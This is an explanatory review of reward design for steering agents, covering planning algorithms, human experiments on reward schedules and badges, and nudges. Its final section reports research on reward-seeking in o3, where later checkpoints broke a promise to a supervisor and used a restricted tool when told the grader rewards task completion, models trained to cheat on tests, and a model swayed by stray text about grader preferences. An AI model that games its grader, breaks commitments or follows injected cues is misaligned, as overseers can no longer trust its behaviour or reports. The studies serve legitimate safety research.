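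STAR, by Ben-Porat and colleagues, uses the fact that the knapsack problem is easy when the budget is a small number of units. It applies to trees, where each state can be reached from only one earlier state. The algorithm starts at the ends of the branches and records the most that the principal can earn from each state with 0 units of budget, 1 unit, 2 units and so on. At each earlier state, it subtracts the price of each action from the available budget and finds the best way to divide the remainder among the states that may follow. In the three-state example, B and C are each worth 7 to the principal with a budget of at least 5, and nothing with less. At the start, the algorithm finds that the best division of 10 is 5 for B and 5 for C.

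This works because exact payments do not change what a state is worth to a consistent agent, so the price of an action doesn't depend on bonuses further along the branch and the algorithm never has to revise it. This isn't true for a biased agent that knows the bonuses in advance, as the example of the present-biased agent above showed. In *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues study how to guide such agents in a different model, due to Kleinberg and Oren, which represents a multi-step project as a weighted graph.

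STAR may have to exceed the budget slightly because it rounds each price up to a whole number of units. If the unit in the example were 3, each price of 5 would become 6, and paying for B and C would take 12. A principal limited to 10 would then pay only for A, and its expected gain would fall from 4.67 to 3. Smaller units reduce the rounding but make STAR slower. Halving α multiplies the bound on the running time by 8, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by 16. Ben-Porat and colleagues also show that the principal needs no extra money if the agent will give up a little of its own reward to help.

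STAR does not work when routes rejoin, because it would assign the same state a separate budget for each way of reaching it. DFAR, the other algorithm in the paper, therefore applies the budget only at the end. For each state, it lists the pairs of values that the agent and the principal can obtain from there on. It drops a pair if another is at least as good for both parties and better for at least one. At the starting state, it then picks the pair that is best for the principal among those that leave the agent at most B worse off than its default. In the route example, a budget of 1 allows every pair worth at least 7 to the agent, so DFAR picks (7, 3.5). With a budget of 2, it picks (6, 5).

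The lists stay short because DFAR rounds rewards to multiples of ε. If no single reward exceeds 1, an agent that takes 20 steps can earn at most 20. With ε = 0.01, there are only about 2,000 possible totals, however many routes there are. The guarantee allows an error of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 and the same amount of extra budget. Ben-Porat and colleagues compared DFAR with an exhaustive search on 10,000 random problems and found that DFAR did better than its guarantee. They generated the rewards themselves because the real rewards of a principal and an agent depend on the application and are hard to obtain.

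### The cost of a wrong model

An efficient algorithm can still produce a bad scheme if its model of the agent is wrong. Yu and Ho prove (Lemma 1) that a principal that treats a short-sighted agent as rational may earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what it could have earned.

For example, a principal with a budget of 1 wants an agent to fill in a survey and start a course. The agent loses 1 by filling in the survey, and the principal gains 1. The course gives the agent nothing now and 10 later, and gives the principal 100. Skipping the course gives the agent 1 now. A rational agent would start the course without a bonus, so a principal that expects a rational agent puts its budget on the survey. But a short-sighted agent fills in the survey and skips the course, and the principal gains only 1. It would have gained 100 if it had put the budget on the course. If the course were worth a million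 to the principal, it would miss out on nearly a million.

The lemma concerns the worst case, and a wrong model may do little harm in other cases. The harm depends on which decision the agent's bias affects as well as on the size of the bias. In the example, the mistake is harmful because the bias affects the decision that matters most to the principal.

The principal may not be able to identify the bias by watching the agent. For example, an agent that skips the gym may be the short-sighted one described above, which needs a bonus of 1 now, or a rational one that values the later benefit at only 0.5 and needs a bonus of 0.5. Promising 1 extra at the time of the later benefit distinguishes them, because only the rational agent responds to it. Yu and Ho also simulate a principal who knows neither the rewards nor the bias. They first estimate both from the agent's behaviour with *inverse reinforcement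 learning*, a family of methods that infer rewards from observed choices, and then design the added rewards.

### Learning from responses to offers

Observed choices show what the agent prefers but not by how much. A customer who leaves the shoe shop evidently values leaving more than buying, but the gap might be 1 dollar or 40. Zhang and Parkes point out that agents may find it hard to answer questions about their preferences, and that a principal who can't control the agent's actions can hardly force it into a long interview. They propose learning from the agent's responses to offers instead.

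Their method starts with all the reward functions that would explain the agent's current policy. It then repeats these steps:

1. The principal guesses one of the remaining reward functions, choosing only among those for which some affordable bonus scheme would lead to a better policy than the best one so far.
2. It offers the scheme that would work if the guess were right, and observes the agent's new policy.
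3. If the agent behaves differently from the prediction, the principal rules out the guess and every other reward function that conflicts with the new behaviour.
4. If the new policy is the best so far, the principal records the scheme that led to it.

The process ends when none of the remaining reward functions would allow a better result. The principal can stop without knowing the agent's rewards exactly. For example, if the budget is 5 and the agent has refused an offer of 5, it makes no difference whether the agent would have accepted 6 or 60. Zhang and Parkes prove that the number of rounds has a limit, and in their experiments the method needed very few.

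A principal that wants to keep its total costs low has to weigh what it learns from these experiments with offers against the money they cost. Reddi and Brunskill (2012) study this trade-off in *Incentive Decision Processes*, with a landlord who pays for a tenant's heating as one of their examples. Suppose heating costs the landlord 12 dollars a week at the tenant's usual temperature and 4 dollars at a lower one. The least the tenant would accept for the lower temperature is either 1 dollar or 4 dollars a week, and the landlord considers these equally likely. Offering 4 dollars always works and costs the landlord 8 dollars a week in total. Offering 1 dollar costs 5 dollars in total if the tenant accepts and 12 if not, or 8.50 on average.

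For a single week, the landlord should therefore offer 4 dollars. Over 12 weeks, offering 4 dollars every week would cost 96 dollars in total. It is better to try 1 dollar first. If the tenant accepts, the total is 60 dollars. If the tenant refuses, the landlord offers 4 dollars from the second week on, and the total is 12 + 11 × 8 = 100 dollars. The average is 80 dollars, which is less than 96, so the information is worth more than it costs.

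Planning with hidden preferences is very hard in general, but Reddi and Brunskill show that it is manageable here. When there is only one alternative to the agent's usual action, the principal can summarise everything it has learned as the interval between the highest offer the agent has refused and the lowest it has accepted. With 100 possible payments, there are only 5,050 such intervals, which the principal can treat as the states of an ordinary MDP.

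The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of alternatives, so Reddi and Brunskill also propose an approximation that finds the price of one alternative at a time, starting with the one that would cost the principal least, apart from the payment. In simulations with three alternatives and five payment levels, its costs were statistically indistinguishable from the optimum. A method based only on immediate cost did well over short periods but less well over longer ones. The problem becomes much larger if preferences can change. With one alternative and ten payment levels, the bound on the number of states is on the order of 100 if preferences are fixed and 100 million if they may change three times.

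All of this assumes that the agent does not answer strategically. A tenant who would accept 1 dollar loses nothing by refusing it in the first week, because the dollar only just makes up for the discomfort. The landlord then offers 4 dollars, and the tenant gains 3 dollars a week for 11 weeks, or 33 dollars. If all such tenants do this, the test always costs the landlord 100 dollars, which is more than the 96 dollars it would cost to offer 4 dollars from the start. Reddi and Brunskill prove that honest answers are best for the agent in a single interaction, but not necessarily in repeated ones.

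A similar problem arises when the agent's preferences change with experience. Chen and colleagues consider a principal that wants the agent to choose a target action as often as possible but does not know how the agent's values will change. If the principal has a fixed budget for each period, the best plan is to offer all of it for the target action every time. The agent first tries any alternatives it still prefers despite the offer, and the principal can't speed this up by rewarding them. Even a principal that knew exactly how the agent's values would change could do no better.

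This is still the best plan for getting the agent to choose the target once when a single budget covers the whole period. For repeated choices, Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee even a small fixed share of what a fully informed principal would achieve. Suppose the budget is 2 and the agent currently prefers an alternative to the target by 2. After trying the alternative, the agent might prefer it by only 0.01, and a principal that waited could then pay for the target 200 times. But if the agent came to prefer it by 10, waiting would have lost the principal its only chance. Any such guarantee therefore requires some knowledge of how the agent learns.

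### Schemes that must work for several agents

The principal can look for offers that work for every agent it might face, instead of learning what one agent wants. Savas and colleagues assume that the agent belongs to one of a finite number of types, each with its own rewards. A shop, for example, might identify types by grouping past customers. The principal knows the possible types but not which one it is dealing with. It still wants to get the agent to a target, but it now minimises the expected cost for the type that is most expensive to lead there.

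Suppose a shop wants a customer to buy a games console and then a game. Anna needs a discount of 3 on the console and 1 on the game, while Ben needs 1 on the console and 3 on the game. The shop doesn't know which of them it is serving. If it has to fix its offers in advance, it must offer 3 on each, for a total of 6. If it can adapt, it first offers 1 on the console. Ben accepts, and the shop then offers him 3 on the game. Anna refuses, so the shop raises the offer on the console to 3 and later offers her 1 on the game. Either way, the discounts total only 4.

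Adapting saves money but makes planning harder, because the best offer can depend on everything that has happened so far. Savas and colleagues prove that the adaptive problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. With offers fixed in advance, the problem is NP-complete, which most computer scientists consider easier, though still hard. The problem becomes easy if one type always demands more than the others, because the principal can then plan for that type alone and use a linear program. These results assume agents that consider only immediate rewards, and the problem is no easier for agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead.

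The principal's model may also contain small errors that do not fit into a list of types. *Robust reward design* looks for rewards that still work when the agent values them somewhat differently from what the principal expects. One possible application is network defence, where an attacker has to break into one machine after another, which makes the attack an MDP. The defender adds decoys that look like valuable targets, but can only estimate how attractive they will seem.

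Suppose the defender has a budget of 3. Diverting the attacker to decoy X takes an added reward of exactly 3 and is worth 10 to the defender. Diverting it to decoy Y takes 2 and is worth 8. If the attacker values added rewards 20 percent less than the defender thinks, a reward of 3 is worth only 2.4 to the attacker, which is too little for X but still enough for Y. Spending the full budget on Y therefore gives the defender 2 less than X would if its model is exact, but 8 instead of nothing if the model is off by this much.

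Zhang and Parkes use a simpler safeguard, which requires the target action to beat every alternative by at least ε. If the principal's estimate of each Q-value is wrong by less than ε/2, the agent still takes the target action. The margin costs extra money at each decision and does not protect against larger errors, such as mistaking a short-sighted agent for a rational one.

A public reward scheme for steering many agents at once raises the same problem as fixed offers to one agent of unknown type. A shop that posts its discounts for everyone has to pay 6 to persuade both Anna and Ben, although each would need only 4.

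The problem also gets harder when agents affect each other. Suppose two drivers both use a main road, which takes 14 minutes with two cars and 10 minutes with one. A side street always takes 16. Moving one driver to the side street requires a reward worth 2 minutes. Moving both requires a reward worth 6 minutes for each, because either driver could save 6 minutes by returning to the empty main road. The total rises from 2 minutes to 12, since the reward each driver needs depends on which road the other uses.

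With several agents, the principal therefore has to predict an equilibrium instead of a single best policy. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The same rewards may allow more than one equilibrium, so the principal may not know which to expect. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2024 paper mentioned above, uses learning instead of an exact solution. The principal and the agent take turns improving their policies, and the paper extends the method to several agents in a simple coin-collecting game.

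## Do computed rewards change what people choose?

The methods described so far rely on formulas for how an agent chooses, which people may not follow. Researchers have therefore tested computed rewards on human participants, mostly in simple online games for small sums. The rewards changed what people chose, sometimes by a large margin. But the participants usually could not see which rewards were available, so it is harder to draw conclusions about people who know their options and prefer a different one.

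### A grid game with 300 workers

Yu and Ho recruited 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker received 50 cents plus a bonus based on the points they collected, and earned about $11.50 an hour on average. The workers played six games in which they moved around a grid of 100 squares, each worth a certain number of points. The games resembled the simulations described earlier, in which 30 percent of moves go to a random neighbouring square.

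Yu and Ho made the workers short-sighted by hiding all the points except those on nearby squares. Workers could see one square ahead in two games, two squares in another two and three squares in the last two. A worker who sees only one square ahead has to judge each move by its immediate reward, like an agent with τ = 0.

Yu and Ho randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. The first group played the original games. The second played with rewards that the algorithm had modified in advance. The third played the original games but sometimes saw a message about a possible bonus for moving in a certain direction.

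| | Original games | Modified rewards | Action nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's average gain over the original games, in points | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Cost to the principal, in points | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Moves that match the short-sighted model | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves that match the standard rational model | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

With both methods, the principal gained more points than it spent. The net gains were almost the same, at 69.2 points for reward modification and 68.9 for action nudges. Action nudges brought in more per point spent (2.4 against 1.9), but only the modified rewards might be reusable.

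The short-sighted model predicted the workers' moves much better than the standard model did, but it was still wrong about nearly half of the moves in the first two groups. Guessing at random among four directions would be wrong about three quarters of the time. Steering can evidently work without predicting every move accurately, probably because a worker in a game like this can often make up for a wrong step with the next one.

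The experiment favoured the principal. Workers and principal both wanted as many points as possible, and the added rewards led workers to squares they would have headed for anyway if they had seen the whole map. A principal with a different goal has to outweigh the agent's preferences as well as correct its mistakes. Yu and Ho also simulated this case and found that it generally takes a larger budget. For these simulations, they raised the largest budget in their plots tenfold for reward modification and fivefold for action nudges.

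The experiment's budget was also large enough that workers who behaved as the model predicted would make the best possible decisions. The experiment therefore did not test how well the algorithms divide a scarce budget, which is the hard part of the problem.

Finally, the workers were short-sighted because they lacked information, whereas a person who skips the gym usually knows about the later benefits but gives them too little weight. Someone who lacks information can also use a reward as a clue. Suppose a square worth 50 points lies three squares to the left of a worker who can see only one square ahead. If a message offers 2 points for moving left, the worker can infer that something good lies that way and might move left for that reason alone. This may be why the third group's moves matched the model so much more often, as Yu and Ho suspected. A fourth group that saw the same messages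 without a bonus would have separated the effect of the payment from the effect of the information.

*Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* (2026) models a more open-ended task, designing a chair, as an MDP. When participants received a reward after each step, they acted faster and worked more persistently on the chair's features. Practice may explain some of the extra speed, because the study compares two phases of the task.

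### Steering by timing alone

A principal may be able to steer people without making one option more generous than the other. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced a competition to test how far this can go. A participant chooses between two options 100 times and earns a small reward whenever the chosen option carries one. Each option carries a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials, and a trial can have a reward on one option, both or neither. The designer decides only when the rewards appear, and tries to get participants to choose one option, the target, as often as possible.

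The participants know none of this. They see whether the option they picked had a reward, but not whether the other one did. Someone who always picks the same option collects 25 rewards, and someone who picks at random can also expect 25, so any preference for the target must come from the timing of the rewards.

Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare two ways of designing a schedule. In what they call *choice architecture*, the designer relies on a psychological rule of thumb, such as "first impressions last". In *choice engineering*, the designer uses a mathematical model of how people learn and searches for the schedule that works best in the model. Both approaches work through actual rewards here, so neither produces a choice-architecture nudge.

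There are about 6 × 10^46 possible schedules. To illustrate what a good model can do, Dan and Loewenstein simulated a Q-learner, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of how well each option pays and more often picks the one with the higher estimate. The rule of thumb was to put all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the other option's rewards at the end. With this schedule, the Q-learner chose the target 55 percent of the time. The other schedules gave these results:

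| Model used to design the schedule | Rewards fixed in advance | Rewards that respond to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, the correct model | 64% | 70% |
| CATIE, a different model of human learning | 53% | 52% |

Rewards designed for the wrong model did worse than the rule of thumb. The survey and course example above showed in theory how much harm a wrong model can do. Here, the principal lost nearly all of its influence, since the result was close to the 50 percent of an even split.

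In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a computer to find both the model and the reward schedule. They first trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had already done the task. They then trained a second program to allocate the rewards, giving it a point each time the network chose the target. They used the network for this training because using people would have taken too long.

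Dezfouli and colleagues tried this program on 157 new people, who earned a cent per reward and chose the target 70 percent of the time. The network had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time, so the effect was slightly weaker in people. The researchers compared the result with an even split and had no control group that received rewards at random times.

The program's main tactic is to assign rewards to the non-target option when the participant won't choose it. Suppose the target is the left button, and a participant who has just won several times on the left is about to press it again. The program puts a reward on the right, which counts towards the 25 that the right button must carry, but the participant never sees it. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" a reward. A participant might find 18 rewards on the left and 5 on the right, and conclude that the left button is better.

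In simulations, the program combined this with other tactics. It started with consecutive rewards on the target. Once the simulated participant was choosing the target consistently, the program rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed the choices. If the participant tried the other option, the program briefly rewarded the target more often. It also exploited people who alternate. Someone who tries the right button and finds no reward may go back to the left on the next trial, so the program put the right button's reward on that next trial.

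These tactics depend on whom the program is trained to steer. A program trained on simulated Q-learners led them to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time, but the rate was only 58.1 percent with the network that imitated people. The program trained to steer people reached only 55.2 percent with Q-learners.

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method in two other tasks. In one, which had no added rewards, participants completed 350 trials in which they had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program could change only the order of the symbols. When it chose the order, 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

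The other task was a ten-round investment game. Each round, the participant receives 20 units and can send some of them to the program. The amount sent is tripled, and the program can return any part of it. If a participant sends 10 units, the program receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both sides with 20. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the program to earn as much as possible, it returned a lot at first to gain the participants' trust and then sharply reduced its payments. They also trained a version to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap.

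### Two explanations for the competition's results

The competition tested the submitted schedules on 3,521 people. The best result came from RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), an algorithm that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) present in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They based it on the idea that people like to discover a pattern and see it continue.

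RaCaS at first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. Towards the end, the rewards become more frequent again. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops and returns only after they have gone back to the target for a while. If ten choices of the target in a row bring no reward, RaCaS switches to an easier pattern.

The pattern also helps to hide the other option's rewards. If a participant has worked out that every third press is rewarded, and has just pressed the target twice without a reward, they expect a reward on the next press and are very unlikely to switch. RaCaS therefore puts a reward on both options at that point. It places any remaining rewards for the other option at the very end.

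With RaCaS, participants chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, although this brought them no more rewards on average than choosing at random would have. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues submitted two slightly different versions, which reached 70.4 and 69.2 percent. They conclude that an entry based on a qualitative idea about human psychology beat all the others, and that models in which people learn only from rewards may be incomplete.

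In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to *Beyond intuition* (2025), Hebrew University's news release about the paper, the most effective schedule was based on CATIE and did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE is a model that combines several tendencies, such as following recent trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring.

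Both conclusions can be correct, because the competition had two tracks, which Dan and Loewenstein had announced from the start they would judge separately. Designers in the static track had to fix all the rewards in advance, while those in the dynamic track submitted programs that could respond to each choice. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, and its two versions beat the best static schedule by about 5 percentage points. The organisers' conclusion therefore most likely refers to the static track, because the RaCaS results would otherwise contradict it.

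Even in the static track, the advantage of mathematical models may have been small. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the algorithm's designers, describes the static schedules that the same team submitted. The team put many of the target's rewards early. It put the other option's rewards on trials just after a reward on the target, where participants were unlikely to collect them because people rarely switch right after winning. With the better of these schedules, participants chose the target about 64 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the result for the track's winner, the CATIE schedule. CATIE's lead over this schedule could therefore be due to chance, although it may have clearly beaten other intuitive schedules.

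The success of RaCaS also does not show that intuition works better than a model, because RaCaS could adapt to each participant and the static schedules could not. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, adapting raised the result from 64 to 70 percent, a gain about as large as RaCaS's lead over the best static schedule. The program by Dezfouli and colleagues, which also adapts but relies on a model fitted to data, reached 70 percent as well. The two experiments used different participants, so this comparison is only approximate.

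It is also unclear how much the pattern itself contributed, because RaCaS gives early rewards to the target and hides those of the other option, as the competing schedules did. A direct test would compare RaCaS with a version that gives the same number of rewards at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people were influenced by predictability, a feeling of control or something else, such as a dislike of risk.

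### Badges on question-and-answer sites

Outside the laboratory, much of the evidence comes from badges on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Users earn a badge, which appears next to their name, by taking a certain number of actions, such as voting on other people's posts. Badges are non-monetary rewards that users know about in advance, so they are a form of reward modification.

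*Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) models a website user who has a preferred mix of activities, including time away from the site. Departing from this mix carries a penalty that grows with the square of the change. Earning a badge has some value to the user, but after every action there is a small chance that the user leaves the site for good. If this chance is 1 percent, a user 100 actions away from a badge has a 37 percent chance of staying long enough to reach it, while a user 10 actions away has a 90 percent chance. The model therefore predicts that users will put in more effort as they get closer to the badge.

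Anderson and colleagues also used the model to work out where a site should set a badge's threshold. If a badge is too easy to earn, it soon stops motivating people, and if it is too hard, they don't try. The best thresholds were surprisingly high. For a user who would take 100 actions in total, including 5 of the kind the site wants, the best threshold was 75. A site with two badges for the same activity does better to set their thresholds well apart and make them about equally valuable.

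To test the model's predictions, Anderson and colleagues examined Stack Overflow's records from July 2008 to December 2010. They looked at the Civic Duty badge, which requires 300 votes, and the Electorate badge, which requires 600 votes on questions. Users voted much more in the days before they earned either badge, then almost immediately returned to near their usual level. Most of their other activity on the site stayed the same, so the extra votes mainly took up time they would have spent off the site. However, they voted less on answers as they approached the Electorate badge. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) later found a similar rise and fall for editing badges on Stack Overflow and two related sites.

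These studies line up all users by the day they earned the badge and then average their activity. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, show that this creates a peak even if nobody cares about badges. Suppose a user votes 10 times on half of all days, at random, and not at all on the others. The average is 5 votes a day. But the user can only reach the 600th vote on a day with votes, so the day of the badge always has 10. In general, for a high threshold and a user whose daily activity follows the same random pattern throughout, the expected number of actions on the day of the badge is close to

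mean + variance / mean.

In the example, the mean is 5 and the variance is 25, which gives 5 + 25/5 = 10.

To separate real steering from this artefact, Hoernle and colleagues fitted a model to the daily votes of 6,916 users who earned the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019. The model gives each user a normal level of activity and a separate measure of how strongly they respond to the badge. When tested on users it had not been fitted to, it predicted votes better than a model in which everyone responds equally or one in which nobody responds.

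| Group | Share of users | Behaviour around the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 20.9% | Activity rises sharply, then falls almost to zero |
| Little or no response | 41.8% | Activity stays the same, apart from the artificial peak |
| Others | 37.3% | The model does not describe them well |

At the peak, users who responded strongly cast about 15 more votes a day than usual. They then almost stopped voting, so some of these votes may only have been cast earlier. In a survey of 70 Stack Overflow users, 24 percent gave badges as a reason for taking part. Among those who voted, only 13 percent said badges motivated them to vote.

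The artefact may be larger than the formula suggests, because people's activity often comes in spells. Someone who votes heavily during a quiet month at work is likely to earn the badge in that month, which can look like an effort to reach it. But the spell is about as likely to continue after the badge as to have started before it. Spells alone would therefore produce a gradual decline, so the sudden drop that Anderson and colleagues found is better evidence that some users were working towards the badge.

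No site in these studies assigned badges at random, and the data cover only users who earned one, so people who tried and gave up are missing. Users who earned the Electorate badge are also unusual. They make up 0.18 percent of voters but cast 38.4 percent of all votes, so a strong effect on a fifth of them could still matter a great deal for the site.

Loyalty cards seem to work in a similar way. Hoernle and colleagues cite a study of a coffee shop where customers bought coffee more often as they got closer to a free cup. Customers who did not complete their cards showed no noticeable change.

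### How this compares with ordinary nudges

Choice-architecture nudges have far more evidence behind them, but researchers disagree about what it shows. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues, who estimate the average effect at d = 0.04 (95 percent interval 0.00 to 0.14), where d is the difference between the groups with and without the nudge, divided by the standard deviation. If half of people would make a certain choice without a nudge, an effect of 0.04 would raise the share to about 51.6 percent, and an effect of 0.14 to about 55.6 percent.

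This estimate, by Maier and colleagues, corrects for publication bias. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the average of the published results is too high. In a response published alongside theirs, Szaszi and colleagues argued that there is no reason to expect nudges to have large and consistent effects. Several well-known findings on nudges have also turned out to be false.

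Some nudges have large effects even though the average is close to zero. Frey and Ethayarajh cite a study in which automatic enrolment raised new employees' participation in US retirement plans from 49 to 86 percent, an effect of about 1.1 on the same scale. Letters comparing households' electricity use with that of their neighbours reduced consumption by only about 2 percent. A principal choosing a nudge therefore needs evidence about that kind of nudge more than the overall average. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues add that giving up on nudges too early could do even more harm than endorsing all of them, partly because people would then pay less attention to harmful nudges.

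Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of d = 1.16 for RaCaS, 29 times the 0.04 for the average nudge. But the 1.16 is calculated from each participant's average over 100 choices, which removes much of the random variation and so makes d larger. For a single choice, a rise from 50 to 69.8 percent corresponds to an effect of about 0.5. The circumstances also differ. In the competition, the algorithm controlled everything participants learned about two otherwise identical buttons, whereas an employer or a shop has to influence people who already have preferences and can get information elsewhere.

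Publication bias may also affect research on computed rewards, since designers usually test their own methods. The competition partly guards against this because the organisers chose the measure of success in advance and ran the tests themselves. Yu and Ho's experiment and the one by Dezfouli and colleagues had no such safeguard.

Testing payments and choice-architecture nudges on the same decision would be more informative. In the 2025 budget experiment described earlier, the two were about equally effective. Payments did much worse in a study of retirement saving in Denmark, cited by Frey and Ethayarajh. Each dollar the government spent on tax subsidies increased saving by only one cent, and automatic contributions were far more effective.

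## Can AI decision-makers be steered in the same ways?

A principal can try to steer an AI system by changing the rewards it learns from, by promising the finished system a reward, or by presenting its options differently. The MDP theory best fits the first method, since many AI systems learn by maximising a numerical reward. Training rewards do change behaviour, though not always as the developer intended. In tests so far, promises of money have rarely improved language models' work, while defaults and labels have often influenced these models more than they influence people.

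### Rewards during training

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more than average. For a large language model (LLM), which produces text, an action can be a whole answer. The reward comes from a *grader*, an automated process that scores the answers. A developer who wants different behaviour can add a reward for that behaviour to the score.

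Suppose a model can build a list in the programming language Python with a loop or with a more compact expression called a list comprehension, and does each half the time. The grader scores both styles equally, but the developer adds 0.1 for a comprehension. In the simplest form of training, with a learning rate of 1, each step raises the log-odds of a comprehension, ln(p/(1 − p)), by

0.1 × p(1 − p),

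where p is the current probability of a comprehension. After about 133 steps, the model uses comprehensions 90 percent of the time. A bonus of 1 achieves this in about 13 steps. The size of the bonus therefore determines how fast the model changes, as long as the bonus exceeds any score the model gives up by switching. The starting point matters too. If the model had used comprehensions only once in 1,000 programs, a bonus of 0.1 would take about 10,000 steps to bring them up to half, because the model would hardly ever try the action that earns the bonus. A planning agent like the one in Yu and Ho's model would switch at once.

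This is reward modification, in the terms used above, and the habit it creates stays in the finished model. The bonus is only a number, so the developer spends no money on it. A budget would make sense mainly as a limit on how far the developer is willing to distort the original task.

Training can also teach a model a more general tendency than the developer wanted, such as doing whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Such a model behaves identically to one that does what its users want for as long as the two goals agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency *reward-seeking* and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The team, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, measured it by changing those beliefs.

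They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy.

If the rates are 80 and 30 percent, the gap is 50 points and the model favours the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean it favours the users' preference. The documents have to give the grader and users opposing preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader's might infer that users share it. Højmark and colleagues did not just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the testers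 want. To check the method, they trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to several stages of training o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

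A further test concerned honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its programming task without that tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

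The differences between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves. At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. These versions of o3 also lacked safety training, so the percentages do not describe the model that the public used.

Training an open-weight OpenAI model to cheat on its tests strengthened the tendency, raising the average gap from 33 to 86 points. A second model, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly, changed much less, according to the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

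Anyone who can change a reward-seeking model's beliefs about its grader can steer it without giving it any added reward. In one example from the o3 experiments, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

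### Promises of money

After training, a model usually receives no more rewards, so a promised payment is only a sentence in its instructions. Interest in such promises grew after a social media post suggested that LLMs give better answers when offered a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested the idea on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with offered tips from $1 to $1,000 and a message saying there would be no tip.

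*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Models told they would earn 50 cents per correct answer got 68.6 percent right, compared with 68.1 percent for models told they would earn nothing. When the instructions also asked the models to act as human participants, both groups got 68.6 percent right. Each condition had 3,680 answers, so an average effect of more than about three percentage points would probably have shown up.

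This test might have missed an effect because every version of the instructions already asked the model to be as accurate as possible, and because a cap of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) limited how much it could write, including its reasoning. Four of the tasks also left little room for improvement, although only about a quarter of the answers were right in the two hardest tasks, sudoku and counting zeros.

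Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an LLM always works as hard as its architecture allows. That can't be the whole explanation, because simply telling models to try harder improves some kinds of work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models four writing tasks, such as essays and translations. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, for example saving different numbers of people or animals, and used its choices to fit a utility to each outcome. These utilities predicted 94 percent of further choices. Each model then wrote for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. Other LLMs judged pairs of texts without knowing what the writers had been promised.

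| What differed between the two texts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

If the promise made no difference, the first text would win 50 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the preferred outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so any effect is small. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays increased the effect. Harmful outcomes made the models' work worse, so the models did not simply overlook the promise.

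The MDP theory uses one set of values to explain both what an agent would choose and how it responds to an incentive. Zhou and Ackerman could predict AI models' choices between outcomes almost perfectly from the models' values, but those values did not help predict their effort. This is a problem for applying the theory to promises.

However, action nudges target choices rather than effort, and promises do seem to have some effect on choices. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) let five older models, including GPT-4o, choose one of two tasks and then carry it out. Offering $1,000 for one task made the models considerably more likely to choose it. The effect of such encouragement on work quality varied by model, but telling a model that its work was pointless reliably made the work worse.

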